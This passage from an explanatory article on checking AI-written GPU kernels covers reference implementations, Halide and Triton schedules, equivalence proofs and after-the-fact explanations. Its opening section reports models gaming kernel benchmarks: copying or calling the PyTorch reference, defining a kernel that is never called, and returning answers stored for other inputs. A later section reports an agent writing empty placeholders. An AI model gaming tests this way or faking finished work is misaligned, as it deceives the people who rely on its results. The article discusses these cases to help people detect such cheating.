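Other kernels gave the right output without doing the work the task was meant to test. *Kevin* (2025) describes a small model that often copied the PyTorch reference or called it directly. A stronger model combined the easy operations and left the compute-heavy ones to PyTorch. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six tricks of this kind, including defining a new kernel but never calling it.

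Anyone who reads that last program can see what is wrong, but testing its output doesn't reveal the problem. *SOL-ExecBench* therefore combined checks on the running program with a language model that read the code. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), 453 kernels still appeared faster than PyTorch after the researchers added hidden tests and a fairer baseline, so they also had two language models read the code of each one for signs of cheating.

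### Keeping a plain reference version

A team can keep the three plain loops in the project and automatically compare their results with the kernel's on the same inputs. People can then read the plain loops to see what the kernel calculates.

The comparison has to include matrices that don't divide evenly into tiles. Without `min`, the tiled loops would still work for 1,024 rows, because 1,024 is a multiple of 32, but with 1,000 rows they would run past the edge of the matrix.

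The comparison often also has to allow small differences, because computers round most decimals. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The tiled loops above add the numbers in the original order, but many fast kernels change the order. A tolerance for rounding can let real faults through. *CUDA-L1* found a few kernels that returned an answer stored for a different input and still came close enough to pass.

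Testing the kernel alone isn't always enough. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a complete AI framework and keeps the timing and accuracy checks in separate processes that the kernel can't alter. *SysLLMatic* also inspected every program that had passed its tests. One of 145 short C++ programs had lost its main function, and the optimised version of PMD gave wrong output for 2 of 601 files.

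A reference version doesn't show why the fast version is fast, so it gives little help to someone who has to adapt the kernel to a new chip. Understanding why a kernel is fast still seems to matter. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest entry in which agents given directions by experts produced faster kernels than fully autonomous agents did.

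### Separating the algorithm from the schedule

Some programming languages let people write the calculation once and give the instructions for speed separately. Halide, which researchers introduced in 2012 for image processing, calls these two parts the algorithm and the schedule. In Halide, the matrix example looks roughly like this:

```cpp
// Algorithm: what to calculate
C(x, y) += A(k, y) * B(x, k);

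// Schedule: how to calculate it
C.update().tile(x, y, xo, yo, xi, yi, 32, 32)
          .vectorize(xi, 8);
```

The compiler uses the schedule to write nested loops that divide C into 32 by 32 tiles and process eight numbers at a time. A reviewer can check the first statement without reading the schedule. An AI can try thousands of schedules with little risk of changing the result, since a bad schedule normally makes the program slow rather than wrong.

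The schedule doesn't record why 32 was better than 64, and the reason depends on the chip. A schedule also can't express every optimisation. AlphaDev's shortcuts, for example, changed which comparisons the program makes, so they would belong in the algorithm.

Triton, which Tillet, Kung and Cox introduced in 2019, makes GPU kernels shorter by letting programmers treat a whole tile as a single value. The heart of a matrix kernel can be one line:

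```python
accumulator += tl.dot(a, b)
```

Here `a` and `b` are tiles, and the compiler decides how to divide the work within them. The programmer must still choose the tile size and work out where each tile is in memory, so the calculation and the instructions for speed remain partly mixed. If the kernel is slow, the cause may be a compiler decision that the source code doesn't show.

### Proofs of equivalence

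Unlike tests, a proof can cover every possible input. But no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Wei and colleagues relied on tests because existing checkers for assembly couldn't handle the branches and loops in their programs. Some earlier systems did prove their results correct, but they worked only on small programs without loops.

Narrower problems are easier to handle. Wei and colleagues cite LLM-Vectorizer, which uses a language model to rewrite loops with vector instructions and formally verifies the result. They also cite a 2025 paper by Dubey and colleagues on checking whether GPU kernels for machine learning are equivalent.

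As with SPARK contracts, a proof can't reveal a mistake in the reference. It may also ignore rounding. A proof based on the rules of C could even succeed when a stack canary has been lost, because writing past the end of an array is undefined behaviour.

### Explanations written afterwards

People have explained some of the optimisations that AI systems found. One of AlphaDev's shortcuts replaces the smallest of three values, min(A, B, C), with min(A, B). This gives the same result whenever earlier steps guarantee that C can't be smaller than both A and B. The shortcut looks like a mistake without that context, but a comment stating the condition would be enough for most readers.

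*QiMeng-NeuComBack* (2025) explains an AI-written assembly routine in a similar way. The routine's comparisons produce a row of bits, and a single instruction then finds the position of the first 1, which gives the index that the original C code searched for.

Larger rewrites are harder to explain. Wei and colleagues used language models to help sort Claude Opus 4's changes into nine types, and people checked the results. Changes to loops appeared in 68.2% of the working programs. But most programs contained several kinds of change, and the researchers couldn't tell which ones had made them faster. A team can test whether a particular change explains the speedup by undoing it and checking whether the program still runs just as fast, which would show that the explanation was wrong.

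AI agents don't reliably produce such explanations for a whole program. In an early trial, Archibald and Thijssen let an agent work freely with a decompiler. In programs with hundreds of functions, the agent properly analysed only 10–15% of the functions and began writing empty placeholders for others. Their later system gave agents small tasks, but its similarity check doesn't prove that two programs behave alike.

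### Can fast code be like compiler output?

People rarely read the assembly that a compiler produces, because they can read and change the source code instead. They could treat an AI-written kernel the same way if they had a readable reference and a proof that the kernel matched it. To make a change, they could edit the reference and have the AI generate a new kernel. A rule that limited nesting in the kernel would then slow the program down without helping anyone, because nobody would be reading the kernel.

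The comparison with a compiler is weaker when a team has only tests. A compiler applies the same rules to millions of programs, so people have many chances to notice a faulty rule. A search or a trained model isn't consistent in this way, so each kernel needs its own check. Generating a new kernel after every edit could also take much longer than compiling, and the new kernel might not be as fast.

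Few AI-written kernels come with such a proof yet, and benchmarks have had to add code reading to their tests to catch cheating. Until proofs cover precision and security checks as well as results, someone who understands the hardware should read a kernel before a team relies on it. The rest of the team can usually work from the reference.
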